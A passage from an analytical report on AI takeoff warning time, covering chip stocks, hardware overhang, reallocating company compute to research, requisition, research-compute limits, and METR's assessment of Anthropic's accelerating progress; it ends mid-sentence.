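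But growth of 2.2-fold a year is plausible for the world as a whole. It is at the low end of what Epoch AI expects for 2026, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which examines bottlenecks in chip supply, projects 2.25-fold a year from March 2025 to December 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2022 is higher, at 3.3-fold a year (range 2.7 to 4.1). Using 3 instead of 2.2 moves the date by only two months at threefold software growth.

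The efficiency figures are much less certain. Threefold a year is close to the main estimates used by Tadepalli and by Ho and Whitfill. The sixfold rate applies if AI makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast. Twice today's pace would mean ninefold growth a year, because the gains multiply. The 1.09 figure is the lowest of Tadepalli's four estimates and leaves out improvements that help mainly in large training runs. If it is right and the stock stops growing, the gap takes 27 years to close, and any takeoff is effectively compute-bound.

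The calculation also assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate whatever happens to the stock. In the growth models, software progress eventually slows when compute stops growing, unless r is above 1, so 25 months may be too short for a frozen stock. In a software-only takeoff, efficiency gains would accelerate, so 25 months would be too long.

Freezing the stock would require stopping deliveries, which is much harder than stopping orders. Suppose a government bans new orders on the day of the sign, but a year's worth of hardware is already on the way. The stock still grows 2.2-fold over the next twelve months, which combines with threefold software growth to give a factor of 6.6. Software growth alone closes the rest of the gap in another four and a half months, so the ban moves the date from about 15 months after the sign to about 17. At sixfold software growth, the ban has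 no effect, because the gap closes before the last delivery arrives.

The formula also treats the world's chips as a single pool, but no company controls all of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. To reach the same target alone, OpenAI would have needed 67 to 100 times its own compute. With its compute growing fourfold a year and its software improving threefold, that would take 20 to 22 months, which is longer than the world would need but shorter than many data centre projects take. OpenAI could keep its compute growing at that pace only while other users had chips to give up or suppliers had extra capacity to sell.

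### The hardware overhang

The idea that hardware built in advance could make a takeoff more sudden predates the current building boom. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg set it out in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). They compare two ways human-level AI could arrive. If the software is ready first, people build the AI as soon as hardware is barely good enough, so the first systems are slow, few and expensive, and their number grows only as fast as chips improve. If the software comes last, sufficient hardware may have been spreading for years, and its owners can run many copies at once.

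A hardware overhang is compute that already exists and becomes far more productive once someone finds the right software. The later the software arrives, the larger the overhang. Suppose the missing software would let today's stock of compute do the work of 100 million people. If the software arrives in two years and the stock grows 2.2-fold a year until then, the larger stock would do the work of about 480 million. People who expect AI to take a long time because the software is hard should therefore expect less warning once the software works.

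This also makes pauses less effective than they appear. Suppose everyone stops improving software for a year while deliveries of chips continue. By the end, the stock of chips is 2.2 times as large, so the remaining gap is a factor of 4.5 instead of ten. With software improving threefold a year again, it closes in under ten months. The twelve-month pause has delayed the date by only seven months, and less time is left when work resumes than when the pause began. Pausing both software and deliveries would avoid this, but companies would have to leave chips they had already paid for in warehouses.

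The argument fits today's AI industry only in part. In 2010, one could imagine human-level software suddenly appearing in a world full of computers that people had bought for other purposes. Companies now buy AI chips because AI software is already useful, and they put each improvement to work as it comes. This gradual progress uses up much of the overhang along the way and gives people more warning signs. A large overhang would build up only if a few improvements mattered far more than the others, or if AI research could suddenly make much better use of the chips than today's customers do.

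The overhang also lasts for years. According to the Alphabet statement that Fitzgerald quotes, about 65% of the company's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If AI investment collapsed in 2027, most of the chips bought in 2026 would still work in 2030.

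### Chips that are already busy

Most installed chips are in use, which weakens the claim that hardware is sitting idle until better software arrives. Nvidia's interim chief executive told investors in November that demand still exceeded supply. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the rental price of compute rose by 30% over four months in 2026, after falling by about 30% a year in the past. Companies have also sold much of their future capacity, and Alphabet would have to break contracts to take back what it has sold.

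A company that wanted a large share of the world's chips for AI research would have to take them from someone else. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute use less than half of the world's stock between them. It also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of the compute that the leading AI developers don't use therefore belongs to a few companies, some of which already rent chips to those developers.

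Chips already in use can still be redirected if someone offers a high enough price. Todd estimates that an H100, which rents for about $2 an hour, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote office worker, he expects the rent to rise towards a typical American white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. A company with such an AI could outbid almost every present user. A company may be able to move its own chips from customers to research even faster, depending on how it divides its compute.

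Moving chips between companies has a limit, however. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and increase their share by a third each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world produces chips, so lead times limit their growth again.

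### If the spending stalls

Companies may not be able to keep buying chips in advance at this rate. The four largest spenders had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of $62 billion in the year to September, which Fitzgerald calculates is 70% less than a year earlier. Alphabet's was negative $9 billion in the third quarter, and its shares fell more than 10% in extended trading after the results, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Smaller cloud companies are more exposed, and United Daily News describes worries that rising interest rates will make their debts too expensive.

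Epoch AI says AI spending may not keep growing rapidly after 2026. It calculates that once the leading developers are using most of the world's compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require them to more than double their spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

If spending on chips stalled, the next warning would be only slightly longer, because even flat spending adds chips, but later warnings would lengthen much more. Suppose the stock of compute has just tripled in a year and yearly spending then stays constant, while each dollar buys 30% more compute every year. The stock still grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second. With software improving threefold a year, the tenfold gap closes in about 16 months, compared with 13 if the stock had kept tripling. A thousandfold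 gap takes 54 months to close instead of 38.

Purchase commitments also soften a stall. If Alphabet's managers lost confidence tomorrow, the company would still have hundreds of billions of dollars of supplies on order. Some buyers could renegotiate or resell their orders, but resold chips would still be made. A stall after several years of advance buying would leave a large stock of chips and empty order books. A company that later needed more compute than that stock could provide would have to wait the full lead time for new chips.

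### What the building boom tells outsiders

The orders are themselves a public warning sign. Listed companies publish their spending and commitments every quarter, so anyone can see a jump of almost $500 billion in three months. Someone who believes that compute leads to powerful AI could reasonably count the warning as starting with these orders, before any company reports a software acceleration. By that definition, the warning has already lasted for years.

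Chip orders are a poor guide to when a takeoff might start. Companies buy compute to serve customers, to avoid falling behind rivals and to secure scarce parts before others do. An order looks the same from outside whether the buyer expects a takeoff in 2028 or a steady rise in demand for chatbots. Nvidia's commitments rose by $111 billion in one quarter mainly because of memory contracts, which reflect the market for memory more than progress in algorithms.

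Spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to demand for AI. Microsoft spent $45 billion from July to September instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. United Daily News reports that Microsoft expected some of the spending to move into the first half of 2027.

The rental price of chips may be a better sign, because it responds within weeks to what people can do with compute today. Todd argues that it should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, although he wasn't sure whether the increase in early 2026 was the start of a trend or a temporary effect of new coding tools. But outsiders see the price rise only once a company rents or sells chips in the open market. If a company makes better use of the chips it already has, the price may not move.

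## Company compute accounts: moving existing chips into research

A company that wants more research compute can reassign chips from serving customers or from other projects instead of waiting for new ones. Those chips already have buildings, cooling and power, so hardware lead times don't apply. The gain depends on how much of the company's compute already goes to research.

### How companies divide their compute

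Most public accounts of compute use mix disclosed figures with estimates. Epoch AI's account of OpenAI's 2024 compute relied on press reports about documents the company had shown investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the research figure to $2 billion for 2024. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute.

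Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute. They also estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending ($141 million and $216 million) when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rest of the spending went to experiments, generating training data, and training models that the companies never released.

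Anthropic disclosed more recent figures in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company reported spending $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the R&D share by subtracting from the total the serving cost and the most that free access to Claude could have cost, which left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

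| Company and period | Serving customers | R&D compute, including final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% (press reports) | 74% (estimate) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half (estimate) | About half (estimate) |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 44%, plus up to 5% for free users | At least 52% (estimate) |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 27%, plus up to 7% for free users | At least 66% (estimate) |

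The 2025 figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI gave a larger share of its compute to customers and Anthropic gave a larger share to research, but both spent far more on R&D compute than the year before. Anthropic's R&D compute spending grew almost fivefold between the two half-years, mostly because its total compute spending grew 3.8-fold. The larger share going to R&D contributed a further factor of 1.3.

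None of these accounts separates the compute used for experiments from the compute used by AI agents doing research. Anthropic began publishing measurements of its compute use in September 2026, but the figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* divide research compute by purpose. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of research compute went to safety work. Within research that AI carried out itself, safety work's share was about 12%.

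The number of agents gives a rough idea of their compute use. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If one H100 can run ten AI workers, as Todd estimated for models at the level of GPT-5, these agents would occupy 3,000 H100s. Anthropic had the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Newer models probably need more compute, but even if each agent needed a whole H100, the agents would use less than 3% of Anthropic's chips. Experiments probably take most of the research compute, and a company could run many times more agents without moving many chips.

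### One move worth 17 months

Suppose a company gives 20% of its compute to research and decides to give it 60%. It takes the other 40% from customers and shelved projects, and the move takes a few weeks. Research compute has tripled. If the company had kept the share at 20% and waited for its compute to grow 2.2-fold a year, it would have needed

ln 3 / ln 2.2 ≈ 1.4 years,

or about 17 months. An observer who counted on those 17 months as warning would have lost them.

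The company can't triple its research compute this way again, because that would require 180% of its chips. Even if it stopped serving customers and doing final training runs, research compute could grow only by another factor of 1.7. After that, it would again have to wait for new hardware.

The leading companies also start with much more than 20% of their compute in research. Assuming final training runs take a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, research took about 45% of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and about 60% of Anthropic's in early 2026. The table shows what they would gain by raising research to 90%, which leaves a little for their most important customers. The last column uses the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's computing power in 2024 and 2025.

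| Research share before and after | Increase in research compute | Same as growth at 2.2-fold a year for | Same as growth at 4-fold a year for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | 3-fold | 17 months | 10 months |
| 45% to 90% | 2-fold | 11 months | 6 months |
| 60% to 90% | 1.5-fold | 6 months | 4 months |

For these two companies, reallocation would therefore shorten the warning time by roughly four to eleven months. A company that now devotes most of its compute to customers or other products could more plausibly triple its research compute.

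How much a single step speeds up research depends on the growth model. If people still do most of the research labour, tripling the compute for experiments raises the pace of research only 1.6 to 1.7 times at elasticities between 0.67 and 1. If AI researchers are so plentiful that compute alone determines the pace, tripling the compute triples the pace.

The effect is larger in the basic software loop, in which every research chip runs AI researchers. If returns to software research (r) are below 1, tripling the chips once causes a temporary burst of progress that leaves software permanently ahead of where it would have been, by a factor of 3 raised to the power r/(1−r). That factor is 3 at r = 0.5 and 81 at r = 0.8, though the larger gain takes a long time to arrive in full. If r is above 1, the tripling shortens the run-up, which would fall from 16.65 months to about 3.6 in the worked example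 from Li and colleagues. This ignores experiments and retraining, so the real effect would be smaller, but a company that moved its chips just after the alarm could still use up much of the remaining warning time.

### What slows the move

No company is known to have tripled its research compute within weeks, so the speed in the example is an assumption. Anthropic's practices make that speed plausible. The company told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and podcastalpha's *Anthropic is Winning* reports that the company holds daily meetings to divide compute among uses.

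The most obvious cost of moving chips from customers to research is lost revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used $2.38 billion of compute to serve customers and earned $16.29 billion from them, so each dollar of compute it moved would have cost it almost $7 in sales. Businesses that had built products on Claude might also demand compensation or switch to a rival for good.

Yet Anthropic could afford to lose that revenue for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Ignoring salaries and other costs, the cash would cover those deals for about 15 months with no revenue. The loss would deter a company much less if it believed a takeoff was months away than if it expected to need its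 customers in two years.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company would not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that made it harder to serve customers, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

Contracts with suppliers hardly restrict moving chips into research, because companies rent chips for any purpose. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even for capacity it doesn't use, which gives it a reason to keep the chips busy. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may not have operational control over the chips its partners use for this. Epoch AI's figures imply that such sales took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models may have taken up to a quarter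 as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet.

A chip that serves customers may also be in the wrong kind of cluster for large experiments. Answering a question takes a small group of chips, while a large training run needs many thousands with fast connections between them. Chips moved from serving customers can immediately run research agents, generate training data, and do much of the work of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. They are less suited to experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If those experiments are the scarce input, as in the frontier-experiment version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate, moving the chips would help much less than the tables suggest.

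Location and chip type matter for the same reason. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025. One campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of them, with the computing power of 470,000 H100s. The rest of Anthropic's fleet included Nvidia and Google chips, and engineers have to adapt and tune code for each type. Anthropic has already done much of this work for its models, but a new experimental design might at first run well on only one type of chip.

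Research also uses chips less efficiently than a final training run does. Denain and Wu point out that experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, while engineers keep the chips in a final run busy. Tripling the number of research chips may therefore not triple the useful calculation, at least until researchers or their agents have prepared enough experiments to use them all.

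### Merging companies' compute, or requisitioning it

A company that has no more of its own chips to move into research could still get chips from other companies. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI developers had the following compute at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
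| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five companies had about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. Merging all five would have increased OpenAI's compute as much as 19 months of growth at 2.2-fold a year. If the merged company also raised the share of its compute used for research from 45% to 90%, its research compute would be seven times OpenAI's, equivalent to two and a half years of growth at that rate.

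A merger adds no research compute to the world, however, because the other four companies were already using some of their chips for research. Concentrating the compute helps because the five companies no longer repeat one another's experiments or each do their own final training run, and the merged company can run larger experiments than any of them could alone. This matters most if near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck on progress.

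Requisition could go further, because governments could take chips that nobody uses for frontier AI. The stock of working AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s, or seven to nine times OpenAI's share. A few large American companies owned much of it, so the US government would have had few owners to deal with.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a fictional leading company called OpenBrain, includes both forms. China's government directs almost half of the country's AI compute to a group led by one company. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to have most of the compute of OpenBrain's American rivals sold to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5, which is equivalent to 14 months of growth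 at 2.2-fold a year.

In the story, the transfer helps the United States keep its lead while OpenBrain slows down to make its systems safer. The chips could instead speed up a takeoff, so their effect on warning time would depend on who controls them and under what rules. A government that requisitions compute in response to a warning could shorten the warning time that remains.

A merger or requisition would be hard to hide, unlike a change in how one company allocates its own chips. Customers would lose service, shareholders would demand payment, and there would probably be lawsuits. Rental deals attract less attention and can have a similar effect. For example, Anthropic's agreement to rent chips from SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion and runs into 2029. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027. After that,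 SpaceXAI could take back a large block of compute for its own research within about three months.

### Would outsiders notice?

A large move of chips into research would affect customers. They might face tighter usage limits, higher prices or a long wait for new models, and they would complain publicly within days. But all three also happen without such a move. Anthropic told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so it would have to ration Claude even if its research share never changed. Podcast Digest interprets the limits on Claude's users as a choice to protect research, but outsiders can't check this. A company may also delay a model because it is unsafe or disappointing.

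A company could also move chips to research without making its service worse. Suppose it uses half of its compute to serve customers, and a software improvement makes serving them twice as efficient. It can then move a quarter of its chips to research and still serve the same customers equally well. If research already had the other half, its compute grows by 50%. Anthropic has been making its models cheaper to serve, partly through efficiency, and the share of its compute that went to paying customers fell from 44% to 27% while revenue grew 14-fold. Rationing would reveal a shift to research only if the company moved chips faster than efficiency gains freed them.

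The size of final training runs is also a poor guide to a company's R&D compute spending. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Financial accounts are more direct but slow. Anthropic's figures for January to June became public in late October, so a change in allocation in January would have stayed hidden for about nine months, and one in July wouldn't have appeared in those figures. Regular quarterly reports would shorten the delay to a few months, which is still too long if a company moves its chips into research within weeks. The accounts may also still combine research with final training.

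More frequent disclosure would give the best warning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the public should be able to track, alongside AI's share of the research and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. The safety share Anthropic has published covers one sample week, and the company chose how to classify the work. A useful alarm would require weekly figures for research's share of all compute, under definitions that the company can't change on its own. An evaluator could then report a jump in that share from 45% to 60% without revealing what the experiments were about.

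### Limits on research compute

A government could also try to prevent the jump by limiting research compute. If a law capped the growth of each company's research compute at 2.2-fold a year, a tripling would again take 17 months. Customers could still use AI, and companies could still buy chips to serve them, so this would cost the economy less than a limit on all compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's view of how much of Anthropic's speed-up is due to AI and argues that his analysis favours restrictions on research compute. Extra research labour is worth much less without extra chips to test the resulting ideas, so when AI multiplies that labour, a company has a strong incentive to increase its research compute too. A limit would prevent that increase.

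The growth formula with equal weights roughly shows how much a limit would slow progress. Suppose AI has made research labour ten times as large, and the company would triple its research compute if the law allowed. The table gives speeds as multiples of today's pace of software progress.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with the limit | Pace without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
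| 0.83 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

At an elasticity of 0.67, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five months with the limit and less than two and a half months without it. The limit would work less well if labour and compute substitute for each other as easily as Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate suggests. Companies could then make up for much of the missing compute with more AI researchers, although running them would take some compute too.

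The argument for limits is stronger at the end of the process. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, only compute limits the pace. Restricting compute would still slow progress at that point, even though restricting people's research hours no longer would. Anthropic also wrote that the world should have the option to verifiably slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

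Enforcement is the main objection. The same chip can serve customers and run experiments on the same day, so inspectors would have to check what the chips are used for. Cloud providers could help, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from other companies. But a provider may know only how many chips an AI company rents, and Google and Meta supply their own AI developers with compute. Evaluators inside the companies could check job records, but this would give more people access to valuable secrets.

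Companies could also relabel research as commercial work. An agent that improves a commercial product's code may be doing research that also speeds up training, and an experiment on live customers is both service and research. Exempting safety work would create another loophole, whose size would depend heavily on how companies classify work that serves both purposes. In its figures, Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, but a less cautious company could count it as safety work. Without any exemption, however, a limit might reduce safety research, which already receives a small share of compute.

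A limit on research compute alone would leave companies free to spend more on final training runs. At OpenAI in 2024, these runs took about 7% of all compute, so they could have grown about 14-fold within the company's existing compute. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that companies could keep increasing the compute for their training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving those runs a larger share of the total. Under a research limit, a company might train a much bigger model sooner than it had planned. Legislators could prevent this by limiting research and final training together.

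Better software would weaken any fixed legal limit on chips. If efficiency triples every year, the same number of chips can run nine times as many experiments after two years. To keep the number of useful experiments from growing, the limit would have to fall every year, and someone would have to measure software efficiency reliably enough to set it. A fixed limit would work better if research is constrained by a shortage of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, as long as those runs keep growing.

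Companies are unlikely to adopt such limits alone. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will pace its development only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate its own research. A national law would solve this within one country, but foreign competitors could catch up, and they may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on its answers, and Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent a larger share of its R&D compute on final training than OpenAI did. Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, though, so it is unclear how much followers save. MiniMax's disclosed R&D compute spending was about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's in 2024. A company that depends on copying would also have to find its own improvements once it caught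 up.

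## Observations inside AI companies in 2026: is software speeding up without extra compute?

Company accounts usually combine experiments with final training runs, so outsiders can't tell how much of a company's software progress depends on extra chips. METR investigated this inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's pace of progress to roughly double. Whether faster growth in research compute was a cause is still disputed.

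### What METR could examine

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received from Anthropic. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute figures, headcount, spending on running AI agents over time, internal surveys, and counts of merged code. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

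METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which the company could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even researchers who saw all of it were unsure how to combine it.

Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up, and Mowshowitz reports that the company also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public can therefore see much less of the evidence about why progress accelerated than of the evidence that it did.

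### Twice as fast on one index

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

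The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices. Overall, METR judges that the rate is about twice the old one, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of the steep climb since then isn't real and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores misleading and 1.9 the better estimate. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

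A safety document for the released model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

METR also gives reasons why the index could be misleading. It covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. If progress then was a fifth below normal, the current pace is only about 1.5 times normal. But the measured rate could understate future progress if AI takes over more research tasks.

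### What METR credits to AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. The company is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, so AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's help, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which would mean AI's share has grown since then.

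Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Fully autonomous contributions still matter less, though METR saw some signs that this will change soon. The observed acceleration is therefore weak evidence of how the software loop would behave once people are no longer needed. The loop could weaken if experiments became scarce, or strengthen if human attention is now the main constraint.

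METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its result, although members of the team disagreed about parts of the evidence.

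### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up in labour

Cotra uses the assessment's result to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Because she treats the level of AI as training compute multiplied by software gains, overall progress is the sum of two growth rates:

g = g_C + g_S

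g_C is the growth rate of training compute and g_S is the growth rate of software. To double g while g_C stays the same, software growth has to rise from g_S to g_C + 2g_S, which makes it 2 + g_C/g_S times as fast as before. If software and training compute used to contribute equally, software progress has to triple. If software used to contribute two thirds of the total, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives this range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

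By the square-root rule, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the research labour, if experiment compute is no larger than it would otherwise have been.

In Cotra's last step, researchers use up the easy ideas faster once the speed-up begins, so each new improvement takes more work. The human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months, research labour might need to be about ten times what it would be without AI, but she calls the number very uncertain.

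Cotra compares ten times the labour to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. A team ten times as large would achieve less, because people in a large team duplicate work and wait for one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, no matter how many.

The estimate depends heavily on the benchmark result. The table shows the calculation for different values METR obtained, assuming that software used to contribute half of all progress and leaving out the last step.

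| Overall progress, compared with the old pace | Software progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Squaring magnifies any error in the first column. Under the estimate that includes all developers, AI has made researchers about three times as productive, a large gain but far short of tenfold.

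The calculation also depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which Cotra's rule sets to 1. If the pace of software progress has tripled while research compute has stayed on its old path, then under the equal-weight formula from the growth models, labour must have increased 9-fold at an elasticity of 1, about 12-fold at 0.83 and about 42-fold at 0.67. At 0.5 no amount of labour would be enough, because compute would limit the pace to twice its old value. If METR's result is right, then either labour and compute replace each other fairly easily or Anthropic's research compute also grew faster than before. Easy substitution would favour a software-only takeoff, while faster compute growth would leave the question open.

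### Staff reports and code counts

Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's employees report a productivity gain close to tenfold. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

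Similar claims have met scepticism before. Anthropic reported that staff were four times as productive with an earlier Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passes, whether in meetings, thinking or coding. The post judged this very unlikely and said that believing it would radically shorten the author's timelines. Cotra now infers a range that starts at four.

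People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of what they produce. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey reported a median speed-up of three times but a median increase in value of only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR suspected that even these answers were too high. METR had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and the wording could influence the answers.

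Code counts don't depend on anyone's impression, but they measure only quantity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the increase would still mean coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this calculation.

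The largest gains come from narrow tests. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic reported these figures, and nobody outside the company has audited them.

| What Anthropic or METR measured | Size of the gain |
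|---|---|
| Speed of training code after a model has improved it, April 2026 | About 52 times |
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity with AI, October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Lines of code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Rate of progress on the benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times |

The gains are smaller on measures closer to overall progress. We would expect this if AI helps most with coding, while research also depends on experiments, judgement and training time. A company could therefore report very large productivity gains for months before its models began to improve noticeably faster, and an observer who treated those reports as the warning would start counting warning time too early.

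Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the research AI does, not how fast the research goes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. In August, Claude led 26% of the work at AL4, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but no area had reached AL5. The index doesn't show whether the remaining work limits the pace of research, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge work that AI produced.

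### Training compute is only part of the compute

In a reply published on 28 November, Tadepalli distinguishes training compute from research compute, the chips that Anthropic uses for experiments and for running AI researchers. METR ruled out faster growth of training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but did not rule out research compute. Tadepalli argues that if research compute grew in step with the help from AI, AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up.

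An equation with separate inputs for labour and compute shows how this could happen:

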